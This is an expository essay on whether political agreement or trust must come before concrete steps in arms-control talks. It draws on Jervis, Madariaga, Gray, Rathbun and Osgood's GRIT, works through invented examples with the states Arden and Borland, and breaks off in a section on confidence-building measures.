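# Trust and Sequence in Arms-Control Talks: Must Agreement Come Before Concrete Steps?

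## The dispute over what must come first

In arms-control talks, states negotiate to limit their weapons, let others see them, or give some of them up. Governments have held such talks since the Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907. The talks can stall over what must come first, before anyone discusses numbers of weapons. One side wants a political understanding before it limits or reveals anything, while the other wants to start with small practical measures and expects them to lead to an understanding.

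Two invented countries, Arden and Borland, both have nuclear missiles, and both would be better off if each had fewer. Arden's negotiators want Borland to disclose its arsenal first and say that trust will follow. Borland's negotiators say they will disclose it once Arden accepts their country as a partner. This answer makes Arden suspect that Borland is hiding something, while Borland suspects that Arden wants the data to choose targets. The two governments may want the same treaty and still fail to agree, because each will make its first move only after the other does.

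The Diplomat's *How to Engage China* (2011) described roughly this split between American and Chinese ideas of trust-building, and Zhao (2024) found Chinese officials still asking for a stable political relationship as a precondition for nuclear talks. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi found that China, Russia and the United States all express support for arms control but disagree deeply about its purposes and preconditions.

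### What the terms mean

Larsen (2009), in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*, defines arms control broadly as any agreement by which states regulate part of their military capability. This definition does not require anyone to have fewer weapons. Larsen notes that two states could even agree to increase some kinds of weapon if the increase made a crisis less likely to end in war. Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons. According to *Coming to Terms with Security*, a United Nations lexicon by Tulliu and Schmalberger (2003), its supporters assume that weapons themselves are the main source of tension and war. Arms control does not require that assumption. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin base it on interests that enemies share: avoiding a war neither wants, spending less on the competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms Control Wonk's *Defining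 Arms Control* (2009) calls their formulation the most widely used.

Verification means using inspections, satellites or data exchange to check that a party does what it promised. Tulliu and Schmalberger divide it into monitoring, analysis of the information collected, and the parties' decision on whether someone has broken the agreement. Satellites and seismic stations can monitor a state from a distance without its help, but other monitoring requires the state to declare its stocks, accept sensors at a factory gate or let inspectors in. No method gives certainty. A government needs very intrusive checks if it wants to catch every deviation, but less intrusive ones are enough if it only wants to catch violations large enough to threaten it.

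A confidence-building measure is a usually modest arrangement, such as a hotline or advance notice of exercises, that reduces secrecy without limiting weapons. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, a catalogue from the UN disarmament office, lists measures ranging from exchanges of military budgets to joint sports events for soldiers. It also includes restrictions on troops and weapons, so the category overlaps with arms control. Tulliu and Schmalberger count confidence-building measures as a form of arms control. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, separates the two and describes the measures as voluntary and non-binding. She includes the AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to form in September 2026, because it restrains neither side and has no verification. The narrower usage is more helpful for a dispute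 about order, since a government can accept a hotline while refusing every limit on its forces.

Trust is the belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it (formal models express it as a probability). Cooperation means giving something up to benefit the other side, and it can occur without trust. In *Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship*, Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues (2005) instead define trust as the act of exposing oneself to what another may do, but they also distinguish it from cooperation. For example, someone who asks a stranger in a theatre to watch a coat is trusting the stranger, who cooperates by watching it rather than taking it.

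### Three questions of order

People who argue about "what comes first" may be arguing about any of three things.

The most general dispute is about beliefs, specifically whether states must trust each other before they can begin to cooperate. If trust has to come first, two hostile states can do little until something changes their view of each other. If it does not, they can start cooperating while still suspicious and build trust through their conduct.

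A separate question is whether negotiators settle general principles or specific measures first. *US-Soviet Top-Down Trust-Building* (Yu, 2022) describes an approach in which the highest leaders agree on strategic principles and then create the conditions for cooperation on operational matters. A government can prefer this order for reasons that have little to do with trust. In a centralised state, for instance, officials may have no authority to discuss missile numbers until the leaders have agreed on principles.

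Another question is whether inspection or disarmament should come first. One reason to inspect first is that a promise to destroy 100 missiles means little if nobody knows how many exist. But inspectors who enter a fully armed country learn a good deal about it before it has received anything in return, which is a reason to disarm first. Negotiators can also spread inspections across the process. Tulliu and Schmalberger describe baseline inspections that confirm the declared stocks soon after a treaty takes effect, reduction inspections that confirm the destruction of weapons, and close-out inspections that confirm banned activity at a site has ended.

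Borland could give different answers to these questions without contradicting itself. Suppose its government does not trust Arden and does not expect to for years, but offers to suspend missile tests for as long as talks last. It is then willing to cooperate before it trusts. It wants the two countries to declare jointly that neither will seek superiority, and only then to discuss a ceiling on missiles, so it puts principles first on the agenda. It also wants both sides to scrap some missiles before foreign inspectors visit its bases, so it puts disarmament before inspection. A diplomat from Arden who heard only the demand for a declaration would wrongly conclude that Borland will do nothing until the two countries are friends, and Arden might therefore ignore the offer to suspend tests.

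### Why fear and greed look alike

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the classic account of why states that want only to be safe can still fail to cooperate. In a security dilemma, measures one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. In Jervis's example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy also threatened every country with a coast to raid, trade to intercept or colonies to cut off, whatever Britain intended.

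Jervis sets out the problem with two games. In the Stag Hunt, which he takes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit and leaves the others with nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will stay only if he expects the others to stay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would most like to exploit the other's cooperation. When the players are two states, each state ranks the outcomes of the two games as follows, with 1 as the best.

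| Outcome for the state | Stag Hunt | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| It exploits the other side's cooperation | 2 | 1 |
| Neither side cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| The other side exploits its cooperation | 4 | 4 |

The columns differ only in the top two rows. A state with Stag Hunt preferences does not want to cheat a partner who cooperates, while a state with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences does. But both rank disarming while the other side does not as the worst outcome. Either kind of state will therefore refuse to disarm if it expects the other side to cheat, and outsiders cannot tell from the refusal which preferences it has.

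The damage starts when each side treats the other's caution as evidence of greed. Yamagishi and colleagues describe how this happens in laboratory games. A player who would like to cooperate refuses out of fear, and the partner, seeing the same refusal a greedy player would have made, refuses in turn. They cite a 1977 review by Dean Pruitt and Melvin Kimmel of more than a thousand studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which found that lack of trust did more than greed to prevent cooperation. The finding makes greed a poor default explanation for refusal, but it cannot settle how often states refuse out of fear, because experimental subjects risk far less than governments do.

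Governments have both overestimated and underestimated each other's hostility. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate committee that any nation which felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues. As Jervis points out, this reasoning would make a Soviet objection to the alliance proof of aggressive intent. British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake by treating Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. The right remedy also depends on a state's motives. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, notes that the standard prescription for a greedy state is deterrence, whereas with an insecure state policymakers must consider the security dilemma, in which the same show of strength may add to the state's fear.

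### What the first mover risks

Even if Arden and Borland both prefer the finished treaty to no treaty, they care what comes first because time passes between the first move and the reply, and only one of them is exposed during that time.

The most obvious danger of taking concrete steps first is exploitation, and its seriousness depends on how well a state could withstand being cheated. Jervis observes that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before responding. A vulnerable state can't safely wait. Suppose Arden has 2,000 missiles and Borland has 100, and each reveals the positions of 50. Arden has exposed 2.5 per cent of its force, while Borland has exposed half. Even if both sides describe a step as small and equal, it may be much riskier for the weaker side, which therefore has reason to ask for political assurance first.

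Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring can reveal much more than compliance, since inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Larsen calls arms control a high-stakes gamble partly for this reason. Information, unlike most concessions, also cannot be taken back. If the talks collapse, Arden can resume missile tests, but it will still know where Borland's missiles were last month, though Borland may be able to move them.

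Borland's preferred order puts the risk on Arden instead. Arden must first publicly accept Borland as a partner, and the data it expects in return may never arrive. The declaration does not fully protect Borland either. Jervis stresses that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a new government in Arden could drop the partnership while keeping whatever it had learned.

Going first can also weaken a state's bargaining position, even when nobody intends to cheat. A government that shows how much it wants an agreement invites the other side to threaten to walk away unless it gets more. Jervis adds that a state that stresses how much it gains from cooperation may suggest that it is getting more than its share. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to Schelling the tension between the benefits both sides would share and each side's wish for the best possible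 terms. A state may therefore wait as a bargaining tactic as well as a precaution. Waiting carries its own risk, because states may build weapons in the meantime as "bargaining chips" to trade away later, a criticism of arms limitation that Tulliu and Schmalberger record.

To reduce the exposure, Jervis proposes inspection and, following Schelling, dividing one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct as it goes and loses little if the other defects. But some moves are hard to divide. Recognising a partnership, for example, seems harder to do in stages than revealing missile sites, which a government can do ten at a time.

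### The main answers and what divides them

The agreement-first view is that political agreement, or trust itself, must exist before concrete steps can work. The steps-first view is that concrete steps create the trust that makes wider agreement possible. A third view is that verification can take the place of trust in both accounts. Coe and Vaynman give the sharpest version, writing that there is "no need for trust" with sufficient monitoring.

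Tulliu and Schmalberger also record a middle view, that political settlement and arms limitation should proceed together, with progress in each helping the other. In the preface to their lexicon, the retired American ambassador Jim Leonard gives political settlement the leading role but warns that it will not stay stable forever if the parties remain "armed camps". Professional opinion has also changed. According to Larsen, people once assumed that political tension had to ease before serious arms control could begin, until theorists in the early 1960s argued that a shared interest in avoiding nuclear war was enough to start.

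Part of the disagreement is about whether small steps reveal intentions. A hostile state gives up very little by installing a hotline and might well do it, so Borland would learn almost nothing from Arden's willingness to install one. Borland would learn more from a deep cut in Arden's missiles, but that is the kind of step a frightened government is least willing to take first.

Arms limits require some cooperation, which comes more easily when relations are already good. Critics of arms control, Tulliu and Schmalberger report, infer that it works best when states need it least. If they are right, a treaty followed by warmer relations is weak evidence for the steps-first view, since relations may have already been improving and led to the treaty.

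The hardest thing to judge is whether a state that refuses to negotiate would cooperate if its demands were met. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as aims that states pursue through negotiation, so a state's presence at the table does not prove that it wants to cooperate, nor does its absence prove that it doesn't. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, holds that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia reject the stability the United States wants to preserve. If that diagnosis is correct, a demand for partnership is an excuse, and changing the order of business will not help. But a demand made out of fear is a condition that the other side can choose to meet. Arden's diplomats cannot tell from the wording of Borland's demand which kind it is. They could meet part of it and watch what Borland does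 next, but then Arden would be moving first.

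## The case for political agreement first

The agreement-first view rests on the claim that states arm because of political disputes. Suppose Arden and Borland both claim the same strait, and each builds missiles because it expects to fight over the strait. They sign a treaty that caps missiles at 500 a side. Neither has given up its claim, so each still wants to win the war it expects, and the cap limits its preparations. Arden can hide missiles, or spend the money on bombers, which the treaty does not cover. It can also comply for as long as the cap hurts Borland more, and withdraw once that changes. The two states also compete in the talks over the cap, where Arden will push for whatever number hurts Borland most.

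On this view, the diplomats should have started with the strait. If the two countries agreed on who may use it, most of the missiles would lose their purpose, and both finance ministries would want to get rid of them with or without a treaty.

The argument depends on political conflict being the main cause of the weapons. If each country arms only because the other has missiles, as in Jervis's security dilemma, a cap reduces the source of their fear. That possibility is the main reason to doubt the agreement-first view. Its defenders can accept that weapons add to fear. They need only show that something else started the quarrel between serious rivals and would sustain it without the weapons.

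### Madariaga and Morgenthau

Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish writer and diplomat, came to this view while directing the disarmament section of the League of Nations, the international body founded after the First World War. He watched governments compete in their "eagerness to disarm without loss of military power". *The Real Problem of Disarmament* (1929), the Spectator's review of his book on the subject, describes two methods he contrasted. The direct or technical method deals with the weapons themselves, while the indirect or political method works through arbitration and security treaties. Madariaga thought the technical method led to a dead end if governments used it alone. He described wars as "fits of hostilities in a disease which is the real war", and the disease he meant was constant rivalry, jealousy and fear of a neighbour's progress.

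At the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932, the Soviet foreign commissar, Maxim Litvinov, proposed total disarmament. Madariaga answered with a fable, recorded in TIME's *The Bear's Plan*, in which the animals hold a disarmament conference. The lion looks at the eagle and proposes abolishing talons, the tiger looks at the elephant and proposes abolishing tusks, and so on, until the bear suggests that they abolish everything except the embrace. Each animal can seek an advantage without lying or cheating, simply by proposing a limit that falls on somebody else. American Heritage's *Disarmament Conferences* identifies the practical difficulty as finding a formula that leaves both sides equally strong as they disarm. Talons and tusks have no common unit, so rivals can argue about the formula indefinitely.

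Madariaga wanted an organised world community that would govern common interests and settle disputes, not just a declaration of goodwill. He regarded the Kellogg Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war as an instrument of policy, as a distraction because it left every state fully sovereign and provided for no collective defence. His argument therefore gives little support to a government that asks only for a joint statement.

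Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, made a narrower argument in a Harvard lecture around 1960. According to The Harvard Crimson, he said that "underlying, unsolved political conflicts" blocked any meaningful move towards disarmament, and that such a move would become possible only when the two sides no longer feared each other. He said disarmament conferences had become "a kind of ritual" in which political problems affected everything but nobody discussed them directly.

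But Morgenthau also thought that nuclear weapons had given the United States and the Soviet Union a shared interest in avoiding destruction. He thought they might keep their arsenals within reasonable bounds if both had forces that could survive an attack. He saw the talks on ending nuclear tests as a sign that they could reach "limited technical agreement". So he put political settlement before disarmament, but thought some concrete steps could come before a settlement. The two governments signed a partial test ban in 1963, with the Cold War far from over, which is consistent with this view.

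### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray allowed fewer exceptions. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that the more strongly states are motivated to fight each other, the less interest they have in significant limits on arms. Borrowing a phrase from the columnist George Will, he concluded that agreements must be either impossible, when hostility makes them necessary, or unimportant, when it does not. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) notes that Gray also coined the critics' familiar complaint that arms control "works best when least needed."

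Gray's conclusion that no arms-control treaty is ever both possible and useful does not follow from his logic alone. Let hostility between two states run from 0 to 1. Suppose they can agree on limits only when hostility is below some level *a*, and that limits do them real good only when it is above some level *b*. Gray's claim is then that *b* is at least as high as *a*. But if *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, rivals whose hostility lies between the two can agree on a useful treaty. States may well need treaties more, and find them harder to get, as hostility rises, but that does not establish where the two levels lie.

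Gray's argument depends on the historical record. He reviewed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the strategic arms talks from 1969 onwards, and concluded that arms control had reflected relations between the powers without changing them. His motto for both periods was "If peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" American officials took him seriously. According to Payne's *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2020), Gray is the only academic quoted in both the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy and its 2019 review of missile defence.

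Michaela Dodge (2026), a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy in Virginia, makes the same case for the present in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*. One of the myths she lists is that negotiating can improve political relations on its own. In her account, adversaries use talks to restrain the American weapons that trouble them most while keeping room for their own. In 1972, Moscow signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and the SALT I agreement on offensive missiles. Dodge points out that it then greatly increased the number and lethality of its strategic warheads. In 2002, by contrast, the United States left the ABM Treaty, and the two countries went on to sign a treaty reducing their offensive forces. Relations were fairly good at the time, as Gray would expect.

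In remarks at a September 2025 symposium, printed in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), Dodge said that real reconciliation "will lead naturally to reduced military requirements". She cited the agreements of the 1990s as evidence and said that the reverse does not happen. Susan Koch, a former Pentagon official, described four violations at the same meeting: Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that breached the ABM Treaty, Iraq's defiance of UN disarmament demands after the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea's nuclear programme. Only the Soviet case ended well, when Moscow admitted the breach and dismantled enough of the radar to disable it. In three of the four cases, Koch said, the violator generally cared far more about breaking the rules than other governments cared about enforcing them.

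That imbalance is what we would expect if the agreement-first argument is right, since a state with strong political reasons for wanting a weapon will take risks to have it. But four violations cannot show how often states comply. The winners of a war also imposed the limits on Germany and Iraq, so those cases are weak evidence about treaties that both sides chose. The Soviet case fits Gray's argument fairly well, since Moscow admitted its violation in 1989, as the Cold War was ending.

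These sceptics think the rival's aims have to change, and do not recommend that Washington negotiate a statement of principles with Moscow or Beijing. Dodge faults the Biden administration for relying on arms control instead of deterrence in the meantime. A Chinese official who asks for a stable relationship first and an American who expects every treaty to fail may agree only that politics drives weapons.

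### Rathbun on generalized trust

The political scientist Brian Rathbun studies what leaders believe before negotiations start. In *Before Hegemony* (2011), he argues that states need some trust in each other before they can build an international institution. Many scholars hold instead that states build institutions because they distrust each other, and that the institutions then create trust by monitoring conduct and deterring betrayal. Rathbun asks how states that distrust each other manage to build the institution in the first place.

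Rathbun distinguishes strategic trust from generalized trust. Strategic trust depends on information. Arden trusts Borland to keep a particular bargain because it can see that keeping it is in Borland's interest. Generalized trust is a prior belief that others are mostly trustworthy, and a person brings it to dealings with strangers as well as friends. Psychologists have measured it by asking people, before a laboratory game, how they expect others to play. People who expect cooperation cooperate more, even when everyone faces the same payoffs. Those who do not expect it often defect even in games like the Stag Hunt, where both players do best by cooperating. Trusting players stop cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting, so they are not simply gullible.

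Rathbun argues that this belief matters most when a state commits itself in advance to acting in situations it cannot foresee. One example is a pledge to defend any member of an alliance against any attacker. A state that makes this pledge may wait decades before it needs anything in return, so it cannot learn from repeated exchanges whether its partners are reliable.

Rathbun tests the argument on American debates over the League of Nations and the United Nations. Because the politicians in each debate faced the same world, he reasons that their country's situation cannot explain their disagreement. In the League debate, which ended with the Senate rejecting the treaty, President Woodrow Wilson wanted wide membership and a pledge to protect every member. He believed that moral obligation would hold the League together without a world government, and once told his daughter that "most people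 are fundamentally good". His main opponent, the Republican senator Henry Cabot Lodge, feared that other members would drag the United States into their wars. Lodge's allies complained both that the League had no force behind it and that it asked too much of its members. Rathbun takes this combination as a sign of low trust, because people who expect cheating think a strong authority is necessary but will not hand power to one.

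Rathbun can't survey these politicians, so he relies on indirect measures. He collects their statements about human nature and records how much they worried that other countries would exploit, entangle or abandon the United States, or leave it to pay for their defence. He also uses ideology scores based on votes in Congress, because psychologists have linked conservative views to a belief that the world is dangerous. Across ninety Senate votes on the League, senators' ideology scores had a correlation of 0.83 with how often they sided with Wilson.

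Party loyalty probably accounts for much of this. The correlation was 0.42 among Democrats alone and 0.18 among Republicans, though the Republican figure rises to 0.49 if Rathbun leaves out seven traditional isolationists. A conservative Republican could have voted against Wilson for reasons that had nothing to do with trusting foreigners. Rathbun accepts that none of his measures is ideal by itself, and bases his case on all of them supporting the same conclusion.

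Trust affected the design of the UN. Early State Department plans would have let the organisation use force without every great power's consent, provided that two-thirds of a council approved, including three-quarters of its permanent members. The Roosevelt administration later added a veto and dropped the near-automatic guarantee, largely to win over less trusting senators such as Arthur Vandenberg. Once they had a way out, distrustful politicians were willing to cooperate, and the Senate approved the UN Charter with only two votes against.

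Neither case is an arms negotiation, and generalized trust can exist alongside deep suspicion of a particular rival. Rathbun's theory is also awkward for governments that want principles first. He argues that open-ended commitments require generalized trust beforehand, whereas strategic trust grows out of exchanges in which each side soon gets something back. A deal in which each side destroys 50 missiles is such an exchange. Partnership is an open-ended commitment, so if Rathbun is right, Borland is asking Arden to start with the part that needs the most trust.

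### What agreed principles are for

One reason to agree on principles first is to settle what restraint is for. A government can want this even if it doesn't expect the principles to end the conflict or create much trust. Suppose Arden wants to make a surprise attack less likely, and Borland wants smaller arsenals. Arden may welcome missiles on trucks because they are hard for an attacker to destroy, so their owner need not fire early. Borland may want to ban them because they are hard for inspectors to count. Until the two governments agree on an aim, their experts can argue about these missiles for years without addressing the underlying disagreement.

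Principles can also help each side interpret later steps. If Borland stops testing missiles, Arden's analysts may suspect a shortage of money or a technical fault. If the two countries have already declared that neither will seek superiority, the halt looks more like Borland keeping its word, and Borland would have to explain any new tests. A principle can cover weapons that nobody has invented yet, too. Rathbun borrows the political scientist John Ruggie's idea that general principles are rules for a whole class of actions and apply whatever a state's interests are in a particular case. A commitment not to seek superiority would apply to a new type of drone that a ceiling on missiles would not cover.

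A political agreement is also meant to protect arms talks from unrelated disputes. Suppose a patrol boat from Arden sinks a fishing vessel from Borland. Borland's government wants to show its anger, and suspending the talks is an easy way to do so. If Borland's leader has publicly promised to keep the talks separate from other disputes, he or she would lose some credibility at home and abroad by suspending them. Without such a promise, hotlines and inspections are easier to cancel in the next crisis.

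Governments have sought quite different kinds of political agreement. France between the world wars demanded security before it would disarm, the United States and the Soviet Union signed Basic Principles in 1972, and China now asks for a stable political relationship. A guarantee of military help gives a state that fears attack something it can use in a war, while a declaration has practical value only if leaders would lose something by breaking it.

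### Objections and replies

Rivals have signed limits while their conflict continued, as they did with the ABM Treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that successful past agreements served several purposes at once, without a solid consensus on what arms control was for. Over the ABM Treaty's lifetime, its creators and supporters used it to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage. This weakens the case for settling principles first, because requiring everyone to agree on the purpose might have broken up the coalition behind the treaty.

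Dodge would point to the growth in Soviet warheads after 1972. But SALT I limited missile launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile, so Moscow could add warheads without violating the agreement. Her defenders might answer that this proves her point, because rivals agree only to limits that leave them free to build what they want. That is a fair criticism of SALT I, but it applies less easily to the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences that both countries had been developing.

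Another objection is that a settlement may never come, and that waiting for one gives generals an excuse not to disarm. An article in The Spectator (1929) complained that if security must come first, a general staff can change nothing and announce, "We have disarmed to the very limit of our Security." David Lloyd George, Britain's former prime minister, wanted disarmament to come first. In *Europe Still Arming*, written in the early 1920s, he called pacts without disarmament "the paper currency of diplomacy".

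Nuclear weapons made delay more dangerous. In his foreword to Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), the presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner compared governments to people who take an interest in fire protection after the house has burned down. He wanted them to start without "insisting on a blueprint to completion". Dissent's *Arms and the Man*, from the early Kennedy years, mocked foreign-policy realists for applying old lore to a new kind of problem. If, hypothetically, the risk of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, two countries that wait thirty years for a settlement face a total risk of about 26 per cent. Modest limits that cut the yearly risk to 0.8 per cent would lower the total to about 21 per cent, even if the quarrel stayed as bitter as before.

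Defenders reply that limits can instead raise the risk if one side keeps them and the other does not, which Dodge believes has happened to the United States. They can also point out that some conflicts do end, as the Cold War did. Many of them compare conflict to a disease, but this helps their case less. *Disarmament* (1963) argues that cutting weapons treats the symptoms of conflict and does almost nothing to prevent war. But it grants that cuts would reduce the death and destruction if war came, which is a large concession when that war could be nuclear.

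Vague principles can also hide disagreement. Arden and Borland might both promise not to seek superiority, but Arden might count only its own missiles while Borland also counts those of Arden's allies. Each would accuse the other of bad faith, and relations could be worse than if they had signed nothing. The Kellogg Pact had a similar weakness. Germany, Italy and Japan all signed it, and all three had started wars by 1939. Madariaga's followers can answer that the pact was never a real political agreement, but they need a way to tell beforehand whether an agreement is real. If the only test is how governments behave afterwards, they are judging the agreement by concrete steps.

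Gray's paradox is hard to test for a related reason. If its defenders can call every signed treaty unimportant and every failed negotiation impossible, no outcome can count against it. A fair test would fix in advance what counts as high hostility and what counts as an important limit. It would then count against the paradox if bitter rivals gave up a weapon that at least one of them wanted and could have built, and kept to the deal when relations got worse. Evidence against Rathbun would be distrustful leaders who made open-ended commitments without a veto or a way out. To test whether agreeing on principles first helps, researchers could compare talks that began with a declaration with talks that did not. If unrelated crises broke up both kinds about equally often, the declarations did not protect the talks.

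## The case for concrete steps first

Arden and Borland may never agree about the strait. On the steps-first view, they can still do a good deal about their missiles, because neither government wants a faulty radar or a misread exercise to start a nuclear war. They can act on that shared interest now, and each will learn more from the other's actions than from its signature on an agreement.

Schelling and Halperin started from this premise in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). For them, arms control included treaties, informal understandings, and restraint by one side that depended on restraint by the other.

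The dispute over the strait need not prevent concrete steps, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each government values control of the strait at 10 points and counts a nuclear war as a loss of 10,000. Any gain for one government over the strait is a loss for the other. But a measure that cuts the yearly chance of accidental war from 0.5 to 0.4 per cent is worth 10 points a year to each, as much as control of the strait, and it does not affect who gets it.

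The premise can fail if a government prefers to be unpredictable. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) contrasts the arms-control logic that the "Cambridge community" of scholars developed in the 1960s with current thinking on strategic stability, which favours flexibility and freedom of action over predictability. If Arden's generals believe uncertainty keeps Borland cautious, they will see less value in telling Borland what they are about to do.

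### Osgood's procedure

Even when both sides would gain, one of them has to start. Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed a way to start without an agreement in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension reduction. According to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), he wanted to break a waiting game in which each government does nothing and tries to force concessions from the other. He noticed that arms races escalate without negotiation, as one side makes a threatening move on its own, the other answers it, and the moves grow. Osgood thought conciliatory moves could grow the same way.

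Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, recommends that the United States use Osgood's plan in its dealings with Russia. Osgood revised the plan over the years, and Bidgood notes that Osgood's ten criteria of 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the state that takes the first step. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, sets out ten rules and gives the reasons for them.

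1. Announce the general intention. The government declares a policy of reducing tension and stops making threats. Osgood thought that threats and conciliatory moves destroy each other's credibility, so a government cannot mix them.
2. Announce each step some time before taking it, and present it as part of the policy. The notice makes the step less alarming and helps the other side interpret it.
3. Invite a response without demanding a particular one. An exact demand implies a threat of punishment, and Osgood believed that nothing softens a rival as much as its own voluntary act of reciprocating.
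4. Carry out the step on schedule, whatever the other side has replied, and choose steps that it can check.
5. Keep the means of defence. The government must remain able to retaliate after a nuclear attack and to meet a smaller attack with conventional forces.
6. Enlarge the steps as the other side returns them. If it returns nothing, continue with steps of about the same risk.

Osgood also wanted the steps to vary in kind and place, so that a government would not keep weakening itself on one front. His 1962 list included cultural, scientific, economic and legal steps as well as military ones. He wanted governments to persist for a considerable time even without any reply, a rule he admitted "raises the hackles of most military men".

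The open invitation avoids the difficulty in Madariaga's fable, where the animals could not compare talons with tusks. Under GRIT, each side chooses its own step, so they don't have to agree on a formula of equivalence. Bidgood thinks this could help states with very different arsenals.

### Four rounds between Arden and Borland

Suppose Arden has 2,000 missiles, and its generals say they need 1,200 to be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack. Borland has 100. In January, Arden's president announces a policy of reducing tension. As the first step, Arden will stop test-flying long-range missiles for six months from 1 March, and the president invites Borland to respond in any way it likes. Borland's newspapers call the offer propaganda, but Arden stops the tests on 1 March as promised.

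Since Borland has done nothing, Arden's second step carries about the same risk as the first, but in a different area. Arden announces that its patrol boats will stay ten kilometres farther from the middle of the strait, and in May it moves them. Borland still complains of a trick, but for the first time it gives two weeks' notice of a naval exercise.

That small reply is enough for Arden to go further. In the third round it retires 50 missiles and cuts them up in the open, where Borland's satellites can see them. Borland suspends work on a new missile base. In the fourth round Arden scraps another 150 missiles, and Borland invites Arden's officers to the unfinished base to confirm that work has stopped. Borland has now offered some of the disclosure that Arden demanded from the beginning, even though Arden has not made the declaration of partnership that Borland asked for. Arden still has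 1,800 missiles, 600 more than its generals need.

In the second round, Borland could instead have sent its own patrol boats into the water that Arden's had left. Arden still had its boats, so it could have returned them to the old line, explained that it was restoring the earlier position, and gone no further. It would have kept making small offers elsewhere, none riskier than the halt in tests, because Borland had given it no reason to enlarge them. Through its mistake, Arden would have lost control of a strip of water for a few weeks. Osgood's rules leave open when to give up, since a "considerable period" could mean three exploited steps or ten.

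Borland's generals might also conclude that Arden is weak. Osgood thought a rival could see large, hasty steps as a loss of confidence and a reason to be more aggressive, so he relied on keeping steps small and retaining forces. Sending the patrol boats back would also help, since it would show that Arden had moved them by choice. But the longer Arden makes concessions without a reply, the more easily hawks in Borland can argue that Arden can't afford to compete.

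Arden's own politics may cause more trouble. If its parliament votes for a new bomber in the week the missile tests stop, Borland will probably take the bomber more seriously than the halt in testing. Osgood wanted governments to control de-escalation as tightly as they control a war, which is hard for a government that shares power with a legislature.

A hostile Borland could also return the early steps, since it gives up little by doing so and each reply encourages Arden to take a bigger risk. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of trust between states, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a partner who behaved well when little was at stake will do so when the temptation is greater. Suppose Borland loses one point for each of three replies and can then gain 20 by cheating on the fourth step. It would end up 17 points ahead. The rule that Arden must always keep the means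 to defend itself limits how much Arden can lose this way, but it also limits how far GRIT can go. Arden can safely scrap 800 missiles through GRIT, but to go below 1,200 it would need some other assurance.

Osgood could cite years of laboratory experiments, but governments had made only scattered moves of this kind. He counted President Kennedy's initiatives of 1963 as the only real trial, though Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of GRIT at the time, according to Clinton St. Quarterly.

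### How GRIT differs from tit-for-tat

A player using tit-for-tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the other side's last move. If Arden had followed this rule, it would have resumed its missile tests as soon as Borland failed to answer, and the patrol boats would never have moved. One mistake can also make two tit-for-tat players keep punishing each other. If Arden wrongly believes that Borland has cheated, it retaliates, Borland copies the retaliation in the next round, and the two continue by turns. Under GRIT, Arden would keep to its announced step, and the mistake would matter less.

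The drawback is that a greedy rival can collect several concessions before Arden loses patience, whereas tit-for-tat would have given it one. Whether the extra patience is worthwhile depends on how much Arden already trusts Borland. Suppose a frightened Borland has a 30 per cent chance of answering any one step, and a greedy Borland never answers. Arden loses one point with each step and gains ten from a genuine reply. Making up to five steps instead of one raises the chance of a reply from a frightened Borland from 30 per cent to about 83 per cent.

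Let *p* be the probability that Borland is frightened rather than greedy. A single offer is worth 3*p* − 1 to Arden on average. The series of five is worth about 10.5*p* − 5, since Arden can stop as soon as Borland answers but bears the loss from all five steps if Borland is greedy. Arden should therefore offer nothing if *p* is below about 0.33, make one offer if *p* is between 0.33 and 0.53, and plan for five if *p* is higher.

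So persisting with offers requires more trust at the outset than making a single offer, which is awkward for a plan meant for deeply suspicious rivals. A defender of GRIT would reply that each step should give up less. If each gives up only a fifth of a point, five offers beat one whenever *p* is above roughly 0.14. But with steps that small, a greedy Borland can also answer them without losing much.

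### Confidence-building measures

Governments usually negotiate confidence-building measures and apply them to both sides at once, so neither has to take the first risk alone. According to Fisher (1998), in *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building*, the European measures were meant to make military activity more open and predictable, so that each alliance could see that the threats it feared were absent.

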